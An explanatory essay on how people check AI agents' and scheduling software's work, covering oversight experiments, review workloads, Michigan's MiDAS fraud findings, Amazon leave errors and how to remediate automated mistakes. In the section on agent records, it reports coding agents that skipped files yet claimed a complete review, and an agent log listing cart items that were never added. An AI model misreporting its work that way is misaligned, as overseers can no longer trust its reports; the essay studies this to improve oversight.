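Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The other 43 went wrong at different points:

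- In 6 tasks, people relied on the supplied tests alone.
- In 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code.
- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Most people did check, but often in a way that could not have revealed the problem. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running it on a few ordinary charges would not show this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed that defect.

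The task most like scheduling was the hardest. The code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back ones, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single booking. Only one of 12 people fixed the error. A manager checking a rota has the same difficulty because she must think of the case that would expose a mistake before she can look for it.

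An agent asked to check its own work may repeat its original assumption. The store's agent would check the rota against its own note, which lists the cashier as available on Friday. Agents, like people, also seem to have trouble catching errors that look plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

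### Confidence says little about whether the check worked

Participants rated their confidence that the final code met all the requirements. Across the six silent-defect tasks, average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 5, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. So a company would learn very little about a rota's accuracy by asking managers how sure they are of it.

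People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants fixed only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they fixed. They may have felt more thorough partly because they had found something.

The figures on time have the same problem. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Taking longer may help, but the repair itself also takes time.

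Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If this carries over to stores, a manager who knows how to write a rota would review an agent's rota better than one who mainly knows how to use the agent.

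Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%). Between the two halves, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback helps, but everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Participants' vigilance may have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues put little weight on this comparison, and so do I, because only six people contributed to the second figure. By contrast, the students in the Berlin space-capsule experiments kept checking through about 20 correct diagnoses.

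It's hard to say whether 39% is too high or too low for ordinary work. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a manager whose agent is usually right. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and a manager might take more care over someone's pay. The experiment also had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it can't show whether using one led to more defects overall.

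### Does a clearer record help?

One response is to improve the record the agent leaves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study looked at the existing display, which shows the agent's plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Like the assumption about the cashier's Friday, these assumptions were small,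 looked reasonable and changed the result.

The agent's log can also be wrong. When one participant ordered food, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Smyth and colleagues in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files. Reading such a log more carefully won't help unless the reader compares it with other evidence, such as the cart itself.

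The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used a different group of tasks for each type of summary, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty.

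Many participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the store agent's work would also look sensible, because reading the requests, drafting the rota, messaging staff and updating payroll is the right process even if the cashier can't work on Friday.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

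| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48, and the detailed results suggest that error detection did not improve. The published averages imply that participants spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers.

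The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is slightly stronger, although its interval only just excludes zero. The new display may have contributed to this rise by putting a green tick next to each requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong.

I still think a list of assumptions is worth having. Participants liked it, and some in the second study used it to find errors. If the store's agent wrote, "I assumed that 'until Friday' means she can work on Friday", the manager could correct that assumption in seconds. But the agent would have to detect its own assumptions, and the experiment didn't test this because the researchers prepared the lists by hand. Any ticks should come from a separate check, such as comparing the leave dates in payroll with dates that the cashier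 has confirmed.

### Looking at the result instead

People sometimes catch an agent's error by looking at what it produced and ignoring its account of the process. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One scientist worked with a team of agents on three X-ray experiments that lasted more than 50 active hours in total. A lead agent passed work to others that ran the instrument, analysed data, chose where to measure next and produced reports.

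The scientist had asked for measurements that could be as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot of the results that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had never taken effect, and an agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. Rereading the confirmation would have made the scientist more confident that the setting was working.

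Luthra and colleagues used AI models to identify from the complete message logs who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. People and other AI models then checked samples of the results. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught 41–48%. The scientist contributed less than 1% of the text, but 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments came from the scientist catching the agents' mistakes.

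The agents also caught some of the scientist's errors, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. Most corrections (59–68%) involved more than one participant, so it was useful here for the agents and the scientist to check each other's work.

We can't determine from the logs how many errors everyone missed, because the analysis counts only those that somebody corrected. The scientist was also an expert who was watching plots during the experiment. A store manager would need something equivalent, such as a calendar that shows approved leave and scheduled shifts together. The calendar would have to take the leave dates from the original requests, or it would show the same wrong Friday.

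### How much review does an agent need?

Two agents that make about the same number of mistakes can need very different amounts of checking. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 agent systems using 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of case, the agent had to determine whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and give a confidence level with its verdict. The researchers examined which verdicts a hospital could accept automatically and which it should send to a clinician.

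Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Despite its slightly higher score, GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, which would take a clinician 16 hours if each took ten minutes.

This can happen because the benefit of review depends on whether the cases an agent is least sure about are the ones it got wrong. Suppose two agents each make 25 mistakes in 100 cases, and a person reviews the 30 cases in which each agent is least confident. If one agent's 30 cases include 20 of its mistakes, the reviewer can fix most of them. If the other agent's confidence is no better than chance at identifying mistakes, the reviewer will see only about seven or eight of them.

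A perfect reviewer could raise accuracy from 72.8% to 76% by checking a random 12% of cases. The review figures are higher than this, presumably because they allow for imperfect reviewers, for the margin needed to show statistically that a system meets the target, or both. Even at 76% accuracy, almost one case in four is wrong. An employer would want a much higher target for payroll, and meeting it might require so much review that using the agent saves no time.

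### Who has time to check it all?

Agents can produce work faster than an organisation can find people to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague can review before they take effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

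The company coped partly by letting AI review some changes and approve them automatically. This doesn't seem to have caused a large increase in bad code. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of changes that each developer later reversed was 1.4 times its earlier level, while the total number of changes was 1.8 times its earlier level. The share of changes reversed therefore fell, but developers only reverse a change if they find something wrong with it.

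How much an AI reviewer adds depends on whether it catches the errors that people miss. Suppose a manager and a second checker each miss 40% of errors when working alone. If their misses are independent, only 16% of errors get past both. But if the second checker misses 90% of the errors that the manager missed, 36% get past both, so the second check adds very little. An AI reviewer would add similarly little if it read "away until Friday" the same way as the agent.

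*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at publicly available AI software from 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor. That suggests the gap comes from a small number of prolific contributors rather than a general tendency to skip reviews of AI code.

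The review rate for a group labelled "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the missing reviews. A formal review also doesn't show how carefully someone checked the work.

Many organisations avoid part of this problem by limiting how much an agent does before a person intervenes. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues summarise, 68% ran for at most ten steps before that happened. The store could similarly make its agent pause after reading the leave requests. The manager would see 12 short messages next to the agent's interpretations, and at 20 seconds each she could check them in four minutes, before the agent had drafted a rota, messaged anyone or changed anyone's pay. None of these studies tested such a pause, and she might start approving the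 list without reading it, but the evidence she needs would at least be on the screen.

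## Do automated errors do more harm than human ones?

Software that makes fewer mistakes than managers can still do more harm to workers. This can happen if people catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes, if each mistake does more damage, or if a single fault affects every store for weeks.

A short formula separates most of these possibilities:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × h

- *N* is the number of decisions, such as the shifts a chain schedules in a week.
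- *p* is the share of those decisions that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong decisions that someone catches and corrects in time, so 1 − d is the share that reaches workers.
- *h* is the average harm done by a wrong decision that reaches somebody.

For the retail chain, N is 2,000 shifts a week. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers who write rotas by hand get 4% of shifts wrong, and that people catch 70% of these errors before anyone works the shift. The software gets fewer shifts wrong, but people catch only 20% of its errors:

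| Who schedules | Errors made per week | Errors caught | Errors that reach workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, 4% wrong | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Software, 1% wrong | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Software, 2% wrong | 40 | 8 | 32 |

With a 2% error rate, the software makes half as many errors as the managers, but a third more bad shifts reach workers than under the managers. The number reaching workers is the same for both when the software gets 1.5% of shifts wrong.

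These results depend heavily on the detection rates, and the laboratory experiments don't support any particular pair of rates. If people caught half of the software's errors instead of a fifth, workers would get only 20 bad shifts a week from the software with the 2% error rate, fewer than from the managers.

The harm per error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose a manager's error costs a cashier $30 in extra childcare on average, and a software error costs her $60 in lost pay. The managers' 24 errors would then cost workers $720 a week, and the better software's 16 errors would cost them $960.

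### One wrong rule, 1,200 bad shifts

Suppose the law requires a meal break in any shift of six hours or more, but someone codes the rule as "more than six hours". One shift in ten lasts exactly six hours, so the software schedules 200 shifts a week without the required break. Over six weeks, this one mistake produces 1,200 such shifts.

With a 1% error rate, the software would also produce its usual 96 bad shifts in that time, for a total of 1,296, compared with 144 for the managers. In a normal week the software produces eight fewer bad shifts than the managers, so it would take 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to make up for the broken rule. If someone had fixed the rule after one week, it would take only 25 weeks.

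*Correlated errors* like these share a cause, so they affect many people or sites together. The formula doesn't show this because it gives only an average. Suppose each of the 40 store managers has a 1 in 40 chance each year of misunderstanding the break rule, independently of the others. On average, one store a year gets the rule wrong, and more than four do so in fewer than one year in 200. Now suppose all 40 stores rely on one software setting, which also has a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong each year. The average is still one store a year, but in most years no store gets the rule wrong, and about once every 40 years all of them break the law together.

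Whether the clustered errors are worse depends on how many stores the chain can help at once. If one store has a problem, head office can send someone to help, but it can't do that for 40 stores in the same week. On the other hand, someone who finds the wrong setting in one store then knows what is wrong in all of them.

The average also doesn't show who gets the bad shifts. If each employee works four shifts a week, the chain has 500 employees. Spread evenly, the 1,200 bad shifts come to two or three per person. But if the same 50 people always work the six-hour shifts, each of them misses 24 breaks in six weeks and everyone else misses none. The total is the same, but missing 24 breaks in a row is probably much more than ten times as bad as missing two or three.

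People can make correlated errors too. If head office sends 40 managers a memo that misstates the break rule, even the careful ones will make the same mistake.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The closest thing to a real comparison between degrees of automation comes from a government agency, not an employer. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify people who had fraudulently claimed unemployment benefits. The system ran on fixed if-then rules. In a lawsuit over it, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" (*Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG*).

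A later ruling in the same lawsuit, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes how a case could proceed without anyone at the agency making a decision:

1. MiDAS compared a person's benefits with the wages that employers had reported for the quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the system divided the total equally among the 13 weeks.
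2. If the wages and benefits overlapped, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices got an email telling them to check their account, which didn't mention fraud.
3. If the person didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system concluded that she had lied on purpose. It reached the same conclusion if she answered but chose certain options, such as "I needed the money".
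4. It then demanded repayment, a penalty of two to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. If she didn't pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Dividing wages equally could make an honest person look guilty. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks. The system would record her as earning $500 in every week, including the seven in which she had no work.

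The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

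The agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

These percentages are the share of fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. They leave out everyone the system never accused, so they are not the *p* in the formula. If a system wrongly accused 85 people out of a million and rightly accused 15, its reversal rate would also be 85%.

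According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. So the most common mistake was to treat an overpayment as fraud, which could raise a $1,000 debt to $5,000.

### Did the investigators make the difference?

The share of wrong findings was 85% without an investigator and 44% with one. The cases in the two groups were probably different to begin with, so the investigator's involvement may not be the reason for the difference.

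The biggest problem is that the reviewers overturned every finding based on a claimant's failure to respond, whatever else was in the file. This would raise the reversal rate most in the group with the most such findings. That was probably the computer-only group, since the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the other cases as involving both staff and contact with the claimant.

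This could explain the entire gap, but the share of computer-only findings that were based on silence is unknown. If it was 73%, and the reviewers reversed all of those findings and 44% of the rest, the same rate as for the investigators' cases, the overall reversal rate would be 85%.

Even then, the investigators might deserve some of the credit. If they phoned and reached people who had never seen the questionnaire, human involvement added contact with the claimant. But if the agency mostly sent them people who had already replied, the difference came from the cases they were given.

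Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same if-then rules as MiDAS, so their involvement didn't necessarily mean independent judgment. One plaintiff, Michelle Davison, had not answered a questionnaire sent to an address where she probably no longer lived. A human examiner found that she had committed fraud, and his manager approved the finding. She appealed late and won in 2017.

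It isn't clear which findings the computer made alone. The 2017 review attributed 64% of the cases to the computer alone, but the agency had estimated that about 14.8% of its findings potentially came from what the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication". In another plaintiff's case, an examiner swore she had made the decision, but the system's log showed an automatic process had closed the case about four hours after an employee opened it.

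The review is good evidence that the automatic findings were very often unsound, but only weak evidence of how much an investigator helps. A reversal rate of 44% is high in any case.

The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the gap. When the agency was halfway through reviewing the cases that involved staff, it published a breakdown in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed as proof that someone had worked in a particular week. Nearly 5,000 findings that involved staff were therefore reversed for the same reason. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some of the claimants may really have been working.

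The project's consultants had recommended averaging when employers didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. But they had also recommended that MiDAS propose a decision and an examiner review it, similar to the approval version of the scheduling software. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing with the computer would still have been easier than overruling it.

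### What the wrong findings cost

The same halfway figures show that the harm was uneven. By then, the agency had reversed the cases of 6,872 people. Only 13% of these cases called for a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty in the others. It had paid out $722,093, which is about $105 per reversed case, or about $800 per case that called for a refund.

Some people faced far larger demands. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the federal lawsuit, that she owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She filed for bankruptcy in 2016, and the agency, citing the alleged fraud, opposed cancelling her debt. About a month later, it overturned its fraud finding. The court noted that she had regularly deleted the agency's emails, so the system's poor notices weren't the only reason she hadn't replied.

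Refunds don't cover all of this harm. MIRS News Service reports that Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds left out late-payment penalties and court costs, and one spoke of bankruptcies and ruined marriages. These claims come from political opponents of the governor, but a refund can't undo a bankruptcy.

The harm also lasted much longer than the fault. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. People whose pay and tax refunds it had seized brought a separate lawsuit (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

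### Amazon's leave records

People can lose their pay or their job because of errors in leave records. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021), a New York Times investigation by Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford that the human resources association SHRM republished, describes what happened when leave requests surged early in the pandemic. Staff at an office in India had to enter approved leave by hand into Amazon's attendance software, which was supposed to receive it automatically. When they fell behind, warehouse workers on approved leave got notices warning that Amazon would dismiss them for abandoning their jobs.

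This was partly a human error and partly a software error. People entered the data late, and the attendance software treated workers with missing data as absent and sent them warnings. A supervisor who knew that someone was in hospital would probably have asked before sending a warning.

Amazon caught many of these mistakes, but not all. Its staff described some of the worst ones to Kantor and Weise, who discuss their later reporting in *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs* (Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson, 2021). Human resources workers said they could try to reinstate people the company had dismissed by mistake, but that these people often disappeared. The most harmful errors can therefore be the hardest to count, because someone who has lost her job no longer appears in the company's records or complains to her manager.

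Smaller errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma who had just had a baby, noticed that she had been paid $450 instead of $540. She complained, got no quick answer, and eventually emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. Amazon's internal investigation found that the fault had gone undetected for about a year and a half and affected as many as 179 sites. A $90 shortfall looks like an isolated mistake to the worker affected, and nobody at one warehouse could see the same error at the others.

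Amazon said the Times was wrong to suggest that the problems were widespread and ongoing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Amazon shortchanged workers on leave* (2021), the company said that controls introduced over the previous 18 months had reduced the share of people who had an issue while on paid leave to less than 1%. It also told the Times that it was still identifying and repaying affected workers.

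Both claims could be true, because a low error rate can still affect many people at a large employer. If 200,000 people took paid leave, an error rate of 0.5% would affect 1,000 of them. Amazon did not disclose how many people it wrongly dismissed or underpaid, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total harm.

Not every error hurt the worker, so a measure of harm to workers should exclude some cases that a count of errors would include. After a verbal altercation, Amazon told a woman in New York that she had lost her job and could never reapply. The company had not processed her dismissal properly, so its app notified her that she was missing work. She went back and kept her job.

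These events date from 2020 and 2021, when Amazon was planning to connect its leave programs within months and improve the whole system over three years. They aren't evidence of how its leave system works now.

### LanguageLine and the software that worked

A more recent dispute, at LanguageLine Solutions, involves no obvious error. The company employs interpreters who work by phone and video call, for example for hospitals and courts. KERA News' *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, a 2026 report from the US broadcaster NPR, describes what happened after the company switched to scheduling software from NiCE in 2025.

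Interpreters said their days became fragmented. One described having seven hours off and then an hour and a half of work in the evening. Others found unpaid "mandatory involuntary time off" on their schedules, sometimes for the next day or the rest of the same day. Yves Valerus, who supports three children, earned 18% less from LanguageLine in 2025 than in 2024. Some other workers' tax forms showed drops of 5% to 34%. NPR corrected an earlier claim that one part-time worker's income had fallen by 70%, because her tax forms showed no decrease.

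LanguageLine said it had adjusted schedules because of lower-than-expected call volumes and industry-wide difficulties, including new government policies. It acknowledged that schedules had been less predictable than normal and said it was calibrating the system to give staff more stability.

These accounts give no sign that the software malfunctioned. The company used it to forecast calls and set schedules, and the workers object mainly to its objective, which was to match paid hours closely to demand. Daniel Schneider, a Harvard researcher who studies hourly work, told NPR that software like this lets companies pass the uncertainty of their business on to workers. The software may have made almost no errors by its specification, so the formula would give almost no harm, even though Valerus was choosing between her utility bills and the internet connection she needs for work.

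It's also hard to tell how much of the lost pay the software caused. Call volumes fell at about the same time, and a human scheduler with fewer calls to cover would have cut hours too. The broken-up schedules are easier to attribute to the software, since workers said that earlier cuts had not split up their days in the same way. A person making the cuts might have given someone Friday off instead of removing an hour here and there, if only because that is less work to plan.

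### How much does a bad schedule hurt?

Several large surveys have found that workers with unstable schedules are worse off. *Schedule instability and unpredictability* (2016) covered 6,476 hourly retail workers in the United States and found that those with unstable schedules had more economic insecurity and psychological distress. *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) found that among more than 16,000 service workers, those with unpredictable schedules had more trouble falling asleep, woke more often during the night and felt more tired in the morning. The Sector's *Constant changes to work schedules affect health and wellbeing* summarises a study of over 25,000 workers at 80 large firms that also linked unstable schedules to distress and poor sleep.

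The harm may extend to workers' families, so a measure that covers only workers could miss some of it. *Parental Exposure to Work Schedule Instability and Child Sleep Quality* examined five kinds of unstable scheduling and found that each was associated with worse sleep among workers' children.

The most useful evidence for the formula would be a measure of the harm from a single bad shift. Ananat and Gassman-Pines (2020) come closest in *Work Schedule Unpredictability*, because they studied day-to-day unpredictability among working parents in low-wage hourly jobs. They concluded that unscheduled and cancelled shifts may harm parents' well-being, which could ultimately affect their children.

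These studies give reasons to take bad schedules seriously, but they don't provide a value for *h*. Someone whose hours change every week may also have lower pay, a worse employer or a more difficult life outside work, any of which could disturb their sleep. *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers*, which uses surveys from Korea and Europe, notes that most of the evidence on irregular schedules and health comes from shift work or long hours and doesn't measure unpredictability directly. None of these findings separates schedules made by software from those made by managers, who can also cancel a shift at an hour's notice.

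A randomised experiment at the clothing chain Gap gives better evidence about causes, although it mainly measured business benefits. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, researchers assigned 19 of 28 stores to try more stable schedules, including fixed start and end times, the same shifts from week to week, and at least 20 hours a week for some staff. Productivity rose 5.1% because sales increased and labour costs fell.

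The researchers attributed the improvement partly to more effort and less lateness. The stores also received extra money to cover times when they were short-staffed, so stable shifts may not explain all of it. But the result suggests that employers don't always have to choose between schedules that suit the business and schedules workers can live with, so some of the harm from tightly optimised schedules may bring the employer no benefit.

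### The errors nobody counts

There is a good case that people do more harm than these examples suggest. The faulty break rule in the retail chain would produce 1,200 bad shifts in six weeks and lead to an investigation and possibly a lawsuit. But the managers' ordinary errors, at 24 a week, would produce 1,248 in a year. Each would have a different cause and affect a different person, so quite possibly nobody would ever add them up.

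Michigan has the same problem. The system logged each stage of a case, and the agency reviewed tens of thousands of findings, but there is no similar review of the decisions staff made before October 2013. Comparing known errors therefore tends to make software look worse, because a shared fault leaves a record of many similar cases, while scattered human mistakes do not.

Checks on human decisions can also find many errors. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of the cases they heard. The agency had already stopped making automatic fraud findings by then, though some of the cases may be older. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and they often bring new facts to the hearing, so the agency's overall error rate was probably much lower than 41%. Still, the figure suggests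 that errors continued after the agency removed the computer from the final decision.

People can also be inconsistent in ways that a count of individual errors would miss. Suppose a store has ten equally available employees and one unpopular Sunday closing shift a week. If the manager assigned it at random, each person would expect to get it two or three times in half a year. If she dislikes one employee and gives it to him 13 times, every rota can still be legal, fully staffed and within everyone's availability, so no single shift counts as an error. He may be the only person who notices the pattern.

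Software that counts Sunday shifts could prevent this, and its records would make the pattern easy to find. But software can also treat people unfairly, and will then do so every week. A worker with an unfair manager might move to another of the chain's stores, but moving won't help a worker the software treats unfairly if all 40 stores use the same settings.

Managers' inconsistency sometimes protects people too. The consultants in Michigan complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh on claimants. This reluctance probably let some dishonest people keep money they shouldn't have had, but it also gave honest people who had filled in a form wrongly a better chance of dealing with someone who hesitated before charging them four times what they owed.

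Before switching to the software, an employer could compare it fairly with managers by having an auditor check a random sample of shifts from each against the same standard, without knowing which had made them. The auditor would look for patterns across people as well as single mistakes. This would replace the invented figures of 4% and 1% for everyday errors with real ones. A sample from an ordinary month would probably miss a fault that appears once in three years, so the employer would also need to estimate how often such faults occur and how quickly somebody would stop them.

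## How does repairing an automated error differ from repairing a human one?

In some ways, software errors are easier to repair than human ones. An employer can search for everyone affected, rerun the decisions and fix the error at every store by changing one setting. But this works only if the employer has kept the right records, can change the software and still has staff who understand the work. Canada's government has spent ten years repairing errors from one payroll system and hasn't finished.

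The retail chain's software leaves out the legally required meal break in shifts of exactly six hours, which affects 1,200 shifts in six weeks. A manager who writes her own rotas could misread the law in the same way. If her store had five six-hour shifts a week, her staff would miss 30 breaks in six weeks.

In both cases, remediation involves nine steps, though not always in this order:

1. Stop the error.
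2. Preserve the records.
3. Find the cause.
4. Identify everyone affected.
5. Recompute what should have happened.
6. Repair the harm.
7. Correct the system.
8. Check that the correction creates no new errors.
9. Tell the people affected.

### Stopping the error and keeping the evidence

Head office can phone the manager and tell her that six-hour shifts need breaks. She then adds breaks to the ten six-hour shifts in the two weeks of rotas she has already published.

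Changing the software's rule prevents new mistakes in all 40 stores, but someone still has to correct the two weeks of rotas the chain has already published, which contain another 400 shifts without a break. In a city with a Fair Workweek law, the chain may have to pay workers extra if it changes the hours of a published shift.

If a recent update introduced the fault, the chain may be able to *roll back* the software (return to the previous version). This can be the fastest way to stop an error, but it also removes everything else in the update, such as a correction to the rest rule. If the break rule has been wrong since the chain bought the software, there is no good version to return to. Rolling back also doesn't undo the software's decisions, so the 400 published shifts stay wrong until someone changes them.

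Switching the software off would mean writing 2,000 shifts a week by hand. An employer may have to do this without warning if its supplier's system fails. In November 2026, an outage at Workday, which supplies human resources software, locked employees at about 11,500 businesses out of their employer accounts, according to *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* (Phillips, 2026). An employer that depends on such a system needs to keep a copy of its rotas and staff contacts outside it.

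Before anyone corrects the rule, the chain should save the faulty version and the data it used. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), recommends that payroll and timekeeping systems keep a "decision trail" showing the data sources, the rule or threshold applied, what changed, and who made or approved the change. A payslip alone doesn't show these things.

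To rerun an automated decision properly, the chain needs the data, settings and software version that were in use at the time. Suppose a cashier changed her availability in April. If the chain reruns the March rotas using her current record, she gets different shifts for a reason that has nothing to do with the break rule. To repair the manager's mistake, the chain needs only the manager's rotas and her recollection of what she thought the law was.

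### Three test shifts

The manager can explain that she thought breaks were only for shifts longer than six hours. But people can't always explain their mistakes, as the Berlin researchers found with one of their students.

A technician can test the software by entering three shifts that last five hours and 59 minutes, exactly six hours, and six hours and one minute. If only the longest gets a break, the technician has found the fault within minutes. This test would work less well on the manager, because she would see from three almost identical shifts what the tester was looking for.

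The technician still doesn't know why someone coded the rule wrongly or why nobody noticed before launch. If the cause was an ambiguous summary of the law, the same summary may have produced other faulty rules. The chain has to ask people about this, just as it would after the manager's mistake.

### Who missed a break, and what does the chain owe them?

The software takes only seconds to list every six-hour shift without a scheduled break. That list can differ from the list of people who missed a break, because some managers may have added breaks by hand and some shifts scheduled for less than six hours may have run over. The chain therefore has to compare the rotas with the hours people actually worked.

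The time records may be wrong too. Suppose the chain's attendance software has its own, correct break rule and deducts 30 minutes from every shift of six hours or more. If staff work through the break, they aren't paid for it, and the records show that they took it. The Federation of American Scientists lists automatic deductions and edits to recorded time among the ways software can change people's earnings, so an investigator needs to know which entries came from a person clocking in or out.

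The chain then has to calculate what it owes. Suppose the law gives workers an extra hour's pay for each missed break, and they earn $16 an hour. The chain owes $480 for the manager's mistake and $19,200 for the software's.

It may be cheaper to pay for every shift on the list than to find out which ones had no break. If staff did take a break in 300 of the 1,200 shifts, paying for those too would cost $4,800. Checking each shift for ten minutes would take 200 hours, or $6,000 if the checker's time costs $30 an hour. Michigan's unemployment agency took a similar shortcut when it reversed every fraud finding based on a failure to respond.

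Working out what should have happened is harder when one decision has affected others. Say a cashier took an unscheduled break, got a warning for leaving the till, and then lost her regular Saturday shift because of the warning. Paying her $16 repairs very little of this. Someone also has to withdraw the warning and give back the Saturday shift, which someone else may now have. The manager of one store can ask her staff about such consequences, but head office has to search the disciplinary records of all 40 stores.

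### Correcting one rule for 40 stores

Once the programmer changes "more than six hours" to "six hours or more", the rule is right in every store. Retraining the manager fixes only her store, and she may slip back into the old habit. But a mistake in the programmer's correction affects all 40 stores, not just one as a mistake in retraining the manager would.

The chain can check the programmer's work by running the old and new versions on the same six weeks of data. The new version should add 1,200 breaks and change little else. If it adds 1,500, someone needs to explain the other 300. The new rule may be treating two separate three-hour shifts on the same day as one six-hour shift. The chain should also look at the new rotas, because the rule could comply with the law and still schedule every cashier's lunch at the same time.

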